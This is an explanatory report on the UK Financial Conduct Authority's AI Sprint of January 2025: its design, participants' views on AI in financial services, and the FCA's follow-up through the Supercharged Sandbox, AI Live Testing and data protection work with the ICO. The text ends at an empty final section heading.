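# The UK Financial Conduct Authority's AI Sprint of January 2025

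## Why the FCA called the Sprint and how it was designed

The AI Sprint was a discussion event on artificial intelligence in financial services. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets, held it at its London office on 29 and 30 January 2025. According to the FCA's *AI Sprint summary* (2025), 115 people took part, from industry, academia, regulators, technology providers and consumer representatives. They discussed how AI might develop in the sector over five years and how the FCA should respond, but did not write software or make rules.

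The FCA's overall objective is to ensure that the markets it regulates function well. Within that, it must protect consumers, protect the integrity of the financial system and promote competition in consumers' interests. It also has a secondary objective to help the UK economy grow and compete internationally. The FCA therefore has to consider both that firms may harm people with AI and that its own rules may keep firms from using AI well.

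### How general rules reach an AI system

The FCA has no separate rulebook for AI, and its rules seldom require or forbid a particular technology. It prefers outcomes-based regulation, which sets the results that firms must achieve and lets them choose the method. A lender has the same obligations to applicants whether it scores them with a spreadsheet or a neural network. The FCA's *AI Update* of April 2024 explains how this approach applies to AI and draws heavily on two sets of rules.

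One is the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023 for products then on sale and since July 2024 for older "closed" ones. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. In practice, this means designing products that suit their intended customers, giving fair value, communicating in a way customers can follow, and offering proper support.

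When an insurer starts to assess risk with an AI model, some customers will do better than others, and some may be shut out of the market. In the FCA's view, the insurer might not be acting in good faith if the model embeds or amplifies bias that leads to worse outcomes for some groups, unless it can justify the difference objectively. This test doesn't depend on the type of model, but it does require the insurer to check how outcomes differ between groups. The word "might" leaves a lot to judgement, and a cautious insurer would want to know what counts as an objective justification before using the model.

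The other is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), which makes named senior managers answerable for defined parts of a firm. Each has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively. In banks, insurers and the FCA-regulated firms in the regime's "Enhanced" tier, the head of operations normally answers for technology systems and the head of risk for risk controls. These firms must also give a senior manager overall responsibility for each activity and business area.

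If a bank uses a chatbot to handle mortgage enquiries, the senior manager responsible for mortgages is also responsible for the chatbot, because it is part of the mortgage business. Firms in the lighter tiers do not have the same designated operations role, but their senior managers still have statements of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps. In a 2022 discussion paper, the FCA and the Bank of England asked whether firms should appoint a dedicated senior manager for AI, and respondents said existing structures were enough.

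### The position before the Sprint

*The AI Revolution* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, traces the longer discussion that the 2022 paper was part of. Respondents to the paper asked for guidance that regulators would update often, examples of good practice, and better coordination between regulators. They did not want a regulatory definition of AI or AI-specific obligations. In February 2024 the government wrote to regulators and asked each to set out its approach to AI by the end of April. The FCA published its AI Update in response on 22 April.

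The update argues that many AI risks are not unique to AI, so existing rules can deal with them. It also argues that outcomes-based rules adapt to new technology more easily than detailed ones, which can hinder firms in situations their drafters did not have in mind. The FCA then matched each of the government's five AI principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision and get redress) to parts of its rulebook.

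The FCA acknowledged that its framework does not specifically address whether an AI system is transparent or explainable, but pointed to general obligations, such as dealing honestly with customers and giving them the information they need to make decisions.

The FCA also wrote that it might consider "future regulatory adaptations if needed". Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, went a bit further in the foreword, writing that regulation "will have to adapt as well". In *Tackling AI risk in financial services*, the law firm Slaughter and May said the approach could be described as "wait and see", and suggested that guidance on what a good consumer outcome means where AI is involved would be a helpful place to start.

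Six months later, on 17 October 2024, Rusu announced a programme called the AI Lab at an event for the tenth anniversary of the FCA's innovation services (*Ten years of FCA innovation*, 2024). She gave two main reasons. Firms had told the FCA that they were struggling to build and implement AI, and the FCA wanted its policy to be informed by a practical understanding of how firms use AI. As evidence of demand, she said that the Digital Sandbox, an FCA service for testing early ideas, had received 53 AI-related applications since its launch, almost half of the total.

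The Lab started with four parts. The AI Spotlight showcased real projects online and at a one-day event in London. The AI Input Zone was an online questionnaire that opened to anyone in November. The Supercharged Sandbox, then still a plan, would add computing power, richer datasets and better testing tools to the existing sandbox. At the Sprint, people met and debated in person.

The FCA had run sprints before. On its *TechSprints* page, it distinguishes between TechSprints, where teams develop technology and proofs of concept for a specific industry problem, and PolicySprints, where people discuss policy to inform the regulator. Earlier PolicySprints covered subjects such as crypto and open finance. Rusu called the January event an "AI Policy Sprint", which is the more exact name, although the FCA mostly dropped "Policy" afterwards. The trade publication Financial Planning Today reported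 that the Sprint would be an annual event.

The FCA intended the parts of the Lab to inform one another. It scheduled the Spotlight's showcase day for 28 January, the day before the Sprint began, and told Spotlight applicants that their projects would serve as practical examples in the Sprint's discussions. It had asked for projects on four themes: bias and fairness; explainability, governance and transparency; data quality and integration; and compliance and automation. The Lab's outputs would also help the FCA choose focus areas for the Supercharged Sandbox.

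On 21 November 2024, between the Sprint's announcement and the event, the Bank of England and the FCA published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms that bears on the Sprint's purpose. Three quarters of the firms already used AI, up from 58% in the 2022 survey. Data protection and privacy rules were named as a constraint of some size by 62%, and the Consumer Duty and other conduct rules by 49%, though only 5% thought the conduct rules were a large constraint.

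The firms also said what kind of constraint they meant. For the Consumer Duty, 23% complained of a high burden and 13% of a lack of clarity, while most firms mentioned neither. The sample is small and well over half of it is banks, but the results suggest that burden and lack of clarity were separate complaints, which would call for different remedies.

On 16 January 2025, thirteen days before the Sprint, the FCA wrote to the Prime Minister, the Chancellor and the Secretary of State in reply to the government's letter of 24 December about growth. The reply, *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth* (2025), called the government's acceptance that the FCA would "take greater risks" crucial to deep reform. According to Financial Institutions News' *FCA writes to Government on supporting growth* (2025), the existing plans it listed included avoiding additional regulations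 for AI by relying on existing frameworks. Sprint participants could still discuss whether to clarify the existing rules, adjust them or leave them alone.

### Who could take part

The FCA set out the terms in a participation pack for applicants. Applications were due by midnight on 9 December 2024, and the FCA expected to confirm participants by the end of that month. Applicants described their experience with AI, said which role they would like in a team, and gave a first and second choice of theme for the second phase. The FCA chose the participants and assigned them to teams. It said it would try to respect people's preferences but might move people to keep the teams balanced.

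Participants had to attend both days in person. They paid for their own travel and accommodation, and the FCA provided catering. To keep contributions balanced, the FCA did not let any organisation bring a large team, though it set no exact limit.

The pack lists the kinds of people the FCA hoped would apply:

- AI specialists and technologists, from financial firms, fintechs and technology companies
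- representatives of regulated financial institutions
- academics and researchers
- compliance specialists
- professional advisers, such as accountants, lawyers, consultants and financial advisers
- trade bodies and consumer groups
- people from government and other regulators

The list was not exhaustive. The FCA also asked organisations to consider diversity when nominating someone. It directed those who could not attend or were not selected to the Spotlight and the Input Zone.

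Within a team, each person would take one of six roles. The names are a little grand, but the jobs behind them are ordinary enough:

- Visionaries think big and explore future scenarios.
- Optimisers balance that ambition against what someone could practically carry out.
- Technologists keep the discussion to what is technically possible.
- Consumer champions speak for users, and watch for inclusion, fairness and transparency.
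- Ecosystem synthesisers look for partnerships and for collaboration across sectors.
- Closers summarise, link ideas together and keep the team on track.

The roles participants played at the Sprint did not have to match their jobs. A bank compliance officer, for example, could in principle have spent the two days as a consumer champion. Applicants could express an interest in a role, but the FCA warned that they might have to take a different one.

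The FCA described the Sprint as an "ideation event" and asked participants to come as "collaborative inventors", sharing what they knew and working with people from other organisations. They could discuss their involvement on social media, but press releases and other wider communications needed the agreement of the FCA's press office. The FCA advised participants to write "collaboration" rather than "partnership".

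### The two phases

In Phase 1, the FCA asked participants to imagine that five years had passed and AI had succeeded in UK financial services. In this scenario, safe and responsible AI supported consumers and markets in everyday life, and the UK had become a global leader in AI-powered financial innovation, with a reputation for managing the risks smartly. Participants then had to "tell the story of these five years" and map how the UK had got there.

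Planners call this kind of exercise backcasting. It starts from a given outcome and works backwards to find the steps that lead to it. The Sprint's teams would describe what safe and responsible AI in financial markets would look like and how it differed from the present. They would examine current uses of AI, how these might evolve and what new ones might emerge, with particular attention to consumer empowerment, market competitiveness and the governance of technology. They would also discuss what conditions would help the FCA to enable safe adoption. The FCA wanted a practical picture of that future, which the teams could then compare with the rules.

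In Phase 2, teams used that picture to consider the rules. The FCA described this as testing a hypothesis, which it worded as a question: does regulation "need to evolve" for financial firms to adopt AI safely and innovate in beneficial ways, and if so, how? Teams could answer no, but those that answered yes had to say what should change. The FCA wanted examples and use cases so that the feedback would be specific enough to act on.

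For this phase the FCA split participants into smaller teams under three themes: robust processes within firms, good outcomes for consumers, and effective competitive markets. It gave three sample questions and promised more detailed problem statements closer to the date. The FCA did not pair the questions with the themes, but they match in order.

The FCA asked whether more could be done to clarify who is accountable for an AI system and how a firm gets assurance about it, including when the firm outsources the model or uses one developed by a third party. In the November survey by the Bank of England and FCA, a third of the AI uses that firms reported were third-party implementations, and 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because of models that came from outside. Under the SM&CR, a senior manager is still accountable for such a model, but it is harder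 to say what counts as "reasonable steps" when the manager cannot examine how it works.

The question on fairness was whether more could be done to ensure it and avoid bias. The insurer discussed earlier faces this problem, which falls largely under the Consumer Duty. Firms must also obey equality and data protection law, which other regulators oversee.

The last sample question was whether more could be done to help UK financial services compete in developing and deploying AI. It follows from the FCA's secondary objective. Its aim differs somewhat from that of the other two, since a firm might compete better with fewer obligations or with clearer ones.

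All three questions take the form "Is there more that could be done", without specifying who would do it, so a team could propose a new rule, guidance on an existing one, a test facility, or action by the industry itself. The FCA also kept time free in Phase 2 for any other theme or use case from Phase 1 that seemed worth a closer look.

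## What participants expected and what they asked for

The FCA published its summary of the Sprint on 23 April 2025, twelve weeks after the event. It covers both phases and lists four themes common to the teams' discussions. The most detailed accounts of Phase 2 are two digests that lawyers wrote when the summary appeared.

### Uses expected by 2030

Participants expected AI to bring more personalisation for consumers and more automation inside firms. The FCA grouped the expected uses up to 2030 under five labels: AI financial advisers, agents, emotion AI and personalisation, compliance tools, and internal process automation.

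For consumers, the teams discussed virtual assistants and AI financial advisers. They explored how agentic AI, which carries out tasks with limited human direction, could tailor financial firms' services to individuals and reach many more people. An agent might open a savings account and move money into it, for example, rather than just explain how the account works, as an ordinary chatbot might. Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation services, writes in his FCA blog post *AI through a different lens* that participants also discussed existing uses of AI that could help people manage personal loans while still saving.

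Emotion AI is software designed to infer how people feel from their voice, face or words. The FCA didn't describe a use for it. A call centre might use it to notice that a customer is distressed, but a sales team could use it to spot when a customer is most likely to give in. Payne tried something similar at the event. He wrote that he walked in wearing Ray-Ban Meta glasses, "capturing our guests' emotions and feedback in real-time", with AI processing the responses.

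Participants saw opportunities to use AI inside firms to automate regulatory compliance, improve fraud detection and help customer support staff. These uses are closer to what firms already do than an AI adviser that deals directly with the public would be. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told the Treasury Committee in October 2025 that firms had rated roughly 70% of their AI workloads as low-impact (*Oral evidence*, 2025).

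The FCA did not rank the five uses, give dates for them or say how likely participants thought each one was, so the list is better read as what the teams found plausible than as a forecast.

### Conditions for safe adoption

The teams then discussed what firms would need before they could adopt AI safely. The FCA lists measurable success criteria; sound model, data, cloud and technology foundations; staff skills and internal governance; and common standards that let systems work together.

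Even mundane inconsistencies in data can make a model unreliable. If a bank buys a rival, for example, it may end up with two sets of loan records, one listing customers' income before tax and the other after tax. A model trained on both as if they were the same will misjudge some applicants, however well it is designed. Mutton similarly told the MPs that many of the problems with models start in the data.

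Common data standards would deal with the same difficulty between firms. If one lender records a missed payment after a day and another after a month, they can't easily pool their records or compare how their models perform. Participants thought shared definitions would make systems more compatible and allow more innovation, and that transparency and data sharing were crucial to achieving this. The FCA's summary does not identify who should write the definitions or pay for adopting them.

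Participants also said that firms needed to train their staff in AI and govern it effectively. Mutton told the MPs that, in the joint survey of late 2024, only 34% of managements felt they fully understood the complexities of the models they were using.

### Comparing AI with a human process

The most specific proposal in the summary is for success criteria. Participants discussed a measurable way to decide whether to use AI in a given situation. The FCA's example is that AI should "at least be held to as high standards as a human process". The FCA linked this to a possible preconceived mistrust of AI. If people mind a machine's mistakes more than an employee's, a measured comparison would help show whether that is justified.

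This fits how the FCA supervises firms. David Geale, its executive director of payments and digital finance, told the Treasury Committee that firms must test whether their products deliver the right outcomes, and that the FCA can look at the evidence regardless of whether technology or individual advisers deliver those outcomes. Mutton added that a "zero-error approach" was impossible. Staff would also fail a standard of perfection, so the human process is a sensible starting point for judging the AI.

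The difficulty is choosing what to compare. In a hypothetical example, a bank measures how well its staff and an AI system handle requests from 1,000 customers. Of these, 100 are vulnerable, meaning that circumstances such as illness or a recent bereavement make them especially susceptible to harm.

| Invented example | Customers | Errors by staff | Errors by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable customers | 100 | 4 (4%) | 8 (8%) |
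| Other customers | 900 | 36 (4%) | 22 (2.4%) |
| All customers | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 30 (3%) |

Overall, the AI passes easily, with a quarter fewer errors than the staff. But it makes twice as many errors with vulnerable customers, who are least able to cope with a mistake. A bank that looked only at the bottom row would approve the system without noticing that it had made things worse for these customers.

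So the bank has to apply the test to each group as well as to the total. Jessica Rusu of the FCA described the usual method to the same committee: examine the data that goes into a model and the results that come out, then measure the effect against what the firm expected. For this, the bank must know which of its customers are vulnerable. It also needs enough of them in the test, because a difference of four errors among 100 people could easily be chance. (So could a difference of ten among 1,000.)

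Counting errors gives a misspelt letter the same weight as a wrongly refused loan. The bank must also decide which human process to compare against, since a clerk working alone will probably make more mistakes than one whose work a colleague checks. The proposal is a reasonable minimum, but a firm could technically meet it by choosing an error-prone human process for the comparison.

### Firms' processes, consumer outcomes and competition

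In Phase 2 the teams considered the rules under the three themes the FCA had set in advance. According to Emma Radmore's *FCA publishes AI sprint summary*, their discussion of robust processes within firms covered effective internal governance and clear accountability for each use of AI. They also discussed how assurance processes and recognised standards could help. Assurance here means evidence that a system works as it should, such as test results or an audit. A senior manager who must show "reasonable steps" under the SM&CR would find it useful to point to a recognised standard.

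The same teams considered how existing requirements on outsourcing and critical third parties reduce the risks of relying on outside suppliers. A critical third party is a supplier so important to the financial system that the Treasury can place it under regulators' oversight. Outsourcing rules apply to the firm that buys a service, while the critical third party regime applies to the supplier itself.

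On consumer outcomes, Radmore's digest puts transparency first. Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* refers more specifically to telling customers how firms use AI models. Participants also asked whether more should be done to ensure fair outcomes, given that bias could harm vulnerable customers, and whether AI could bring consumers further benefits.

In its own comment on vulnerable customers, the law firm Linklaters said that automation can remove the nuance of a conversation with staff when that would have helped, and that AI can build in assumptions that disadvantage a particular group. It also noted that the FCA had praised the use of an AI tool to check recorded calls for signs that a customer might be vulnerable. A bank could use such a tool to find customers whom its other AI systems are likely to serve badly.

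Participants were least certain about how AI would affect competition. The market may become concentrated if only a few firms develop the models, but AI can also lower barriers to entry. Radmore reports both possibilities without judging between them, and both could happen. A new lender might rent a capable model instead of hiring a large team to build one, which would make it easier to compete with the big banks. But if every new lender rents from the same two or three suppliers, competition among lenders would increase along with their shared dependence on those suppliers.

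Linklaters also lists market risks among the topics, including how principles- and outcomes-based regulation covers them. The FCA had asked the teams whether regulation needed to evolve and, if so, how, but neither digest includes a yes-or-no answer.

### The four common themes

The theme of regulatory clarity comes closest to showing what participants asked for. They stressed that firms need to understand how existing rules apply to AI, and suggested areas where the FCA could "clarify, or build on" its requirements. Clarifying a rule means explaining how it already applies to, say, a credit model, while building on it could mean adding to it. The FCA didn't say which areas participants had in mind for either.

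The next theme was trust and risk awareness. Participants thought trust was vital both inside firms, where senior people have to back a new use of AI, and among consumers, who have to be willing to use it. They agreed that without trust the sector would not get the full benefits of AI. Samantha Paul, of the law firm BCLP, moved trust to the top of the list in her commentary because she considered it the most critical theme and relevant to the others.

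The theme of collaboration and coordination covered regulators at home and abroad, government, financial firms, academics, model developers and end users. The last theme was safe testing, as participants wanted somewhere to try out AI responsibly. They suggested that the FCA use its sandboxes and other innovation services for this and give innovators access to datasets.

Data and governance came up in both phases, but neither is a separate theme. Data falls mostly under safe testing, because innovators need datasets, and under collaboration, because no firm can set common standards alone. It also falls under regulatory clarity, since the FCA named data protection and privacy as an area of uncertainty. Governance falls partly under clarity and partly under trust, because managers need to know what the rules require of them and to have enough confidence in a system to take responsibility for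 it.

A reader who saw only the FCA's four themes might underestimate how much of the work falls to firms. Three of the themes, as worded, lead naturally to something a regulator can offer, whether an explanation, a meeting or a test facility. But much of the work on data and governance, such as cleaning up records and training staff, is for firms themselves to do.

### Payne's account

Payne was fairly new to the FCA and the Sprint was his first, so he wrote about what had surprised him. He said trust matters for growth as well as protection, because it makes senior managers more willing to experiment and customers more willing to try the results. He was more definite about regulation than the summary was. He wrote that firms "aren't looking for more regulation" but want clarity on the rules they already have, and that the FCA was "of one mind" with them.

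That leaves out the "build on" half of the summary's wording. It is also a statement about firms, and only some of the 115 participants represented firms. Payne did not say whether the consumer representatives agreed. The FCA had told the Prime Minister two weeks before the Sprint that it planned to avoid extra regulations for AI, so this was support for a decision it had more or less made.

He was also surprised by how much people talked about "unknown unknowns" as well as the familiar worry about bias. He gave two examples, AI that makes impersonation scams more sophisticated and the sustainability of AI data centres. Both problems are already known, though their size is not. They still widen the discussion, because a firm can govern its own AI well and still have customers who lose money to scammers who use AI.

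### The AI Input Zone

The AI Input Zone, the AI Lab's online questionnaire, closed on 31 January 2025, the day after the Sprint ended. The FCA's *AI Input Zone* page invited a wide range of market participants to reply, and warned that the FCA might publish information about the responses unless they objected. It asked four things:

- which uses of AI respondents were exploring, and what transformative uses might look like in five to ten years
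- what barriers stood in the way, now or in future
- whether current financial regulation was sufficient or needed to evolve
- what specific changes, additions or guidance respondents thought were needed

The questions cover much the same topics as the Sprint, but over a longer future period, and include a direct question about barriers. Two trade bodies for derivatives markets, the Futures Industry Association and its European Principal Traders Association, submitted a joint response on the closing day (FIA, 2025). Their members had mostly begun with work that customers don't see, such as extracting data from documents, summarising research and looking for suspicious trades. They expected AI to help most with customer service, programming and operational efficiency in the short term, and with risk management and fraud detection in the medium term.

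FIA and FIA EPTA listed fourteen barriers. The Sprint teams also discussed several of these, including data quality, the difficulty of explaining a model's results, scarce skills, and responsibility under the SM&CR. Others include limited coordination between regulators, copyright, cyber security, and data centres' use of energy and water, which was one of Payne's "unknown unknowns".

Even so, the associations concluded that current regulation was sufficient and that the sector did not need its own guidance at this stage. That conclusion is somewhat hard to reconcile with their list, which includes future risks from suppliers that existing rules do not manage. They did want public support for voluntary data sharing, particularly to combat money laundering and fraud, with safeguards for privacy and competition.

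The International Capital Market Association (ICMA, 2025), a trade body for the bond market, agreed that much of the industry's AI had operated successfully under existing rules. But it asked for worked examples of how those rules apply to particular uses, partly because regulation does not always define AI clearly. It also asked who within a firm, by department or level of management, should be responsible for the risks of a new use. It said firms were handling this in different ways and were not sure that their arrangements would satisfy regulators in future.

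Both bodies were fairly content with how the existing rules had worked so far. One saw no need for sector guidance, but the other asked for clarification on a central point of the SM&CR. Both represent wholesale markets, whose customers are mostly professionals, so their replies are little help in understanding how AI might treat an ordinary borrower.

*Supercharging the digital sandbox* (Rusu, 2025) gave the FCA's own account of the replies in June 2025, reporting strong support for an approach based on outcomes and principles. Respondents had said that a separate AI framework "wouldn't be helpful at this stage", but firms did want practical help in applying the existing frameworks. This account is consistent with the FIA's opposition to sector-specific AI rules and with ICMA's request for examples. It does not mention the FIA's view that guidance was unnecessary, or ICMA's point that some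 new uses might raise challenges that existing rules do not cover.

Rusu also said of the Sprint that "this engagement formed our outcome-based approach to AI regulation", but the FCA had already set out that approach in its AI Update of April 2024, nine months earlier, so the Sprint could at most have confirmed it.

The FCA has since reopened the questionnaire. According to its *AI Lab* page, it sought views from small firms, typically those with fewer than 100 employees, until 30 January 2026. Both trade bodies had said that the cost of AI could be a problem for smaller organisations. In another round, which ran until 19 June 2026, the FCA asked what was working well in practice and where further clarity would help.

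### Limits of the record

Readers outside the FCA cannot tell from the summary who held which view. The FCA did not attribute opinions to any person, organisation or type of participant, report any votes or dissent, or break down the 115 participants by background. Banks could have disagreed with a consumer group that wanted tougher rules, for example, without the summary showing it.

The FCA also summarised the Sprint's feedback together with the Input Zone's, so it is hard to tell which of the two a point came from. For example, the summary mentions data protection as an area of uncertainty and says that the FCA and the ICO, the data protection regulator, had since written to trade associations about it. Their letter, *Supporting AI, innovation, and growth in financial services* (2025), cites the survey by the FCA and the Bank of England as evidence and does not mention the Sprint. Participants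 may well have raised the issue, but the regulators had reason to act on it even without the Sprint.

The FCA was more informative later in 2025, when it reported the feedback on AI Live Testing, its service for trialling AI in real markets. It charted the respondents by type and used their own wording where feasible.

*From AI Sprint to AI Live Testing*, an article in the trade publication A-Team Insight, reports that participants proposed a single public "AI rulebook" of existing requirements, urged the FCA to set minimum measures of fairness, explainability and robustness, and called for a permanent forum of regulators, firms, vendors and academics. None of these demands appears in the FCA's text, and the article quotes no participant in support of them. They may come from someone who attended, or the writer may have elaborated on the four themes, so they are not reliable evidence of what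 participants asked for.

In Phase 1, the FCA asked the teams to imagine that AI had succeeded and to explain how the UK got there. This was a good way to find out what safe adoption would require, and it produced a useful list. But it gave people much less reason to say that a particular use was a bad idea or to describe how adoption might go wrong. Emotion AI is on the list of expected uses, but the FCA recorded no discussion of whether firms should use it.

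## What the FCA did with the findings in 2025

The FCA ended its summary of the Sprint with five next steps for "the months ahead":

- give innovators a safe space, by launching the Supercharged Sandbox
- consider whether uncertainty about regulation was holding back safe uses of AI
- influence the work of international standard-setting bodies
- work with other regulators on questions they share
- communicate its approach clearly and keep in touch with the sector through the AI Lab

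Some public activity followed under each heading in 2025. But the FCA had planned or started much of it before January, so the order of events is weak evidence of what the Sprint caused. The list omits AI Live Testing, a new service the FCA announced six days later.

### The Supercharged Sandbox

The FCA had already named the Supercharged Sandbox in the Sprint's participation pack, so the Sprint could shape the service but was not the source of the idea. The sandbox is for firms that are still experimenting. According to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* page, applicants must show that their idea is new and feasible, that it could benefit consumers, firms or markets, and that they need the sandbox's support. Successful applicants get several months to build and test the idea in a secure cloud environment, with advice from mentors, and can present their work at a showcase. Taking part does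 not mean the FCA has approved the product.

The FCA announced on 9 June 2025 that it would work with the chip company Nvidia, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA announces launch of Supercharged Sandbox* (2025). Nvidia supplies computing power and AI Enterprise, its software for building and running models. The FCA said these would be added to its existing Digital Sandbox, which runs on infrastructure from the technology company NayaOne.

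Firms also get synthetic data, meaning artificial records made to resemble real ones. Real bank records are confidential, so small firms can't easily obtain them. Napier AI, which makes compliance software, planned to use synthetic data to develop models that detect money laundering, according to FinTech Global's *Napier AI joins FCA Supercharged Sandbox* (2025). It hoped to find complex laundering networks that systems based on fixed rules miss. A good result would be encouraging but not conclusive, since real launderers may use methods that the synthetic records don't include.

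The FCA chose 22 firms from 132 applicants for the first cohort, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. NayaOne's *Inside the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox Showcase* (2026) puts the number at 23 and says they had been building since October. The firms showed their work on 28 and 29 January 2026, almost exactly a year after the Sprint.

In April 2025 the FCA said that insights from the Sprint were shaping the sandbox, but did not say which insights or how. The first cohort's projects included personalised financial guidance, support for vulnerable customers and the detection of financial crime, all close to what the Sprint teams had discussed. This overlap is weak evidence of the Sprint's influence, because firms proposed the projects themselves and the subjects were obvious ones. When the FCA announced the work with Nvidia, it cited its strategy and its letter to the Prime Minister but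 did not mention the Sprint.

### Where AI Live Testing came from

On 29 April 2025, the FCA published an engagement paper, *Proposal for AI Live Testing*. AI Live Testing is for firms that have a proof of concept (a trial version that shows the idea can work) and want to use it in real markets. These firms can't learn from synthetic data how real customers will respond to their AI.

The Sprint is more likely to have led to live testing than to the sandbox. The participation pack does not include live testing in its list of the AI Lab's parts. The engagement paper says that firms' caution about AI was a theme of the Sprint, and that participants stressed the need for "a safe space to test and deploy AI systems". The Supercharged Sandbox does not extend to deployment, so it would meet only part of that need.

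Even so, the idea had other sources. The FCA wrote in its AI Update of April 2024 that it was exploring an "AI Sandbox" for testing the design, governance and impact of AI. In *AI for growth*, the speech that launched the service, Rusu (2025) said that technology and innovation executives had been asking her whether they could use AI in applications for consumers. She didn't mention the Sprint, and neither did the FCA in its press release, which linked the proposal to its five-year strategy and to a "testing gap" that was slowing adoption.

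The FCA probably already had the rough idea. The Sprint gave it further evidence of demand, and perhaps a reason to extend testing to live markets.

### Support and reservations

The FCA took comments until 13 June and received 67 responses. It described them on 9 September in its *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025). It had opened applications for the service two months earlier, on 9 July, so the responses could affect how the service ran but were unlikely to affect whether it went ahead.

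Support for live trials was strong. Respondents thought they would show how models perform with real data and real users. They also hoped the trials would help firms overcome what they called "Proof of Concept (PoC) paralysis", where a trial works technically but goes no further because the firm lacks skills or is unsure of the rules. But only 15 of the 67 responses came from regulated firms. The rest came from consultancies, AI companies, universities, trade associations and others, some of which might hope to sell testing services. One respondent was Advai, a UK AI testing company that later became the FCA's technical partner for the programme.

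Many of the reservations were about whether anyone can test these systems well enough. An AI model may give different answers to the same question, and respondents disagreed on how far firms could validate the more capable models. Some warned that a model can behave very differently in use than in tests. Its performance can also worsen through "data drift", when the data it receives gradually moves away from the data it was trained on. For example, a credit model trained on data from years of low interest rates might misjudge borrowers after rates rise.

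Respondents also asked how well a model must perform before it is ready to use. They wanted to know whether 90% accuracy was enough or it should be 95%, and whether a model could just match a person or had to do much better. The Sprint teams had suggested the human process as a minimum standard, but the question was still open eight months later. One firm said that people inside firms expected AI to be perfect or nearly perfect, even where it already did better than a human reasonably could.

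A few respondents said uncertainty about "reasonable steps" under the SM&CR slowed decisions, because senior managers feared personal consequences. Buying a model added to the difficulty, because suppliers may be unable or unwilling to disclose known biases or margins of error, and some update their models without telling users. Some respondents said firms therefore tended to use only models they had built themselves.

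The FCA had said in the engagement paper that its outcomes-based approach gave firms clarity. Many respondents disagreed, at least in part, saying it was unclear how the rules applied to the design, validation and monitoring of models, especially for credit decisions, advice and fraud detection. Many wanted the FCA to support industry standards, but most did not specify what the standards should cover.

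Respondents were also somewhat wary of the FCA itself. They wanted live testing kept separate from supervision, and a few firms asked for a "safe harbour" that would give firms some reassurance from the regulator if they shared their failures. The FCA promised neither in its later terms of reference.

### How live testing works

A firm can apply if it provides financial services, or supplies AI models that matter to those services, and plans to launch its system within a few months. The FCA may turn away tools for uses such as recruitment or marketing. In April 2025 it proposed that applicants should show effective testing before applying. The *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, issued in January 2026, require only "some pre-deployment testing".

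The trial covers the whole AI system, including the model, the setting in which the firm uses it, the people who oversee it, and the controls on its inputs and outputs. According to *AI Live Testing* (Towers, 2026), this is because the FCA thinks risks and benefits make sense only in the context of a particular use. The same language model could be fairly harmless when it summarises complaints for staff but much riskier when it advises people in debt.

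Each trial has three phases. The engagement paper uses the example of a lender with a new model for credit decisions, which would go through them roughly as follows:

1. **Discovery.** The lender discusses with the FCA and Advai what the model is for, who oversees it and what could go wrong. It might, for instance, deny credit to certain groups.
2. **Framework validation.** The FCA and Advai consider whether the lender's planned tests deal with those risks. The lender might compare approval rates and interest rates across groups and regions, and set out when staff should press a "stop button".
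3. **Testing and evaluation.** The lender uses the model with real applicants, perhaps for a limited number of loans, and monitors it against the agreed measures. It then assesses the results jointly with the FCA.

During the trial, the FCA can give the firm individual guidance, or waive or modify a rule for it. The FCA does not audit or certify the system, and it can end the firm's participation at any time.

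Advai's contract was worth £280,560 before VAT, according to the FCA's procurement notice, *AI Live Testing Support* (2025). The FCA awarded the contract through an open procedure and signed it on 22 September 2025. Advai sees everything firms submit, but its staff have signed confidentiality agreements and work on FCA laptops.

The FCA planned two cohorts of about five to ten firms each. Advai (2025) reported 52 applications for the first. Work with the chosen firms began in October, and on 3 December the FCA named seven of them: Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. Many of their projects were for retail customers, including help with debt, financial advice, and spending and saving decisions. Some of these firms were already testing a version of the AI financial advisers that Sprint participants had expected by 2030. A second cohort of eight firms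 was to start trials in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UK regulator selects firms for second cohort of AI testing programme*.

The FCA first proposed to publish the evaluation in spring 2026, which was ambitious for a pilot that would start in summer 2025 and run for about a year. In January 2026 it moved the date to the end of that year, explaining that testing and evaluating a model can take months. It now says it will publish the report in the first quarter of 2027.

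The measures it suggested for the report include the number of firms that applied and tested successfully, the types of model, and evidence of good outcomes for consumers and markets. They leave out harm and failed trials, and an evaluation without those would provide little evidence of whether live testing makes AI safer.

### Data protection

In a letter dated 10 March 2025, the FCA and ICO invited the heads of trade associations to a roundtable in London on 9 May. The 2024 survey, rather than the Sprint, prompted the letter. The regulators wanted to know where firms were uncertain and where they needed more support with data protection and financial regulation.

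Rathi and Edwards, who lead the two regulators, reported the outcome in a blog post, *Tech, trust and teamwork*, which A&O Shearman's *FCA and ICO collaborate to support responsible AI Innovation* (2025) covered on 2 June. They had heard "very little about specific regulations standing in the way of innovation". Firms understood the broad rules, but many, especially smaller ones, wanted clearer examples of "what good looks like". Sprint participants had asked for much the same.

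An explanation can make a difference even when the rule stays the same. In 2023 the regulators clarified that data protection law does not stop banks from telling customers about better savings deals, and firms have since sent more than 100 million such messages. (Some would presumably have gone out anyway.)

The post's evidence is a little more mixed than its conclusion suggests. Rathi and Edwards also wrote that firms worried about who is responsible when an outside supplier's AI makes decisions that affect customers. They said this made some firms reluctant to go ahead, especially under the SM&CR, so the concern was about a specific set of rules.

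The roundtable led to two main promises: the ICO would write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, and the FCA would hold another roundtable for smaller firms later in the year. The ICO did not publish the code in 2025, and in June 2026 it still listed developing the code among its work for the coming year. The FCA left its guidance until late 2026, so firms that had asked for worked examples in January 2025 were still largely without them at the end of that year.

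### Work with other regulators

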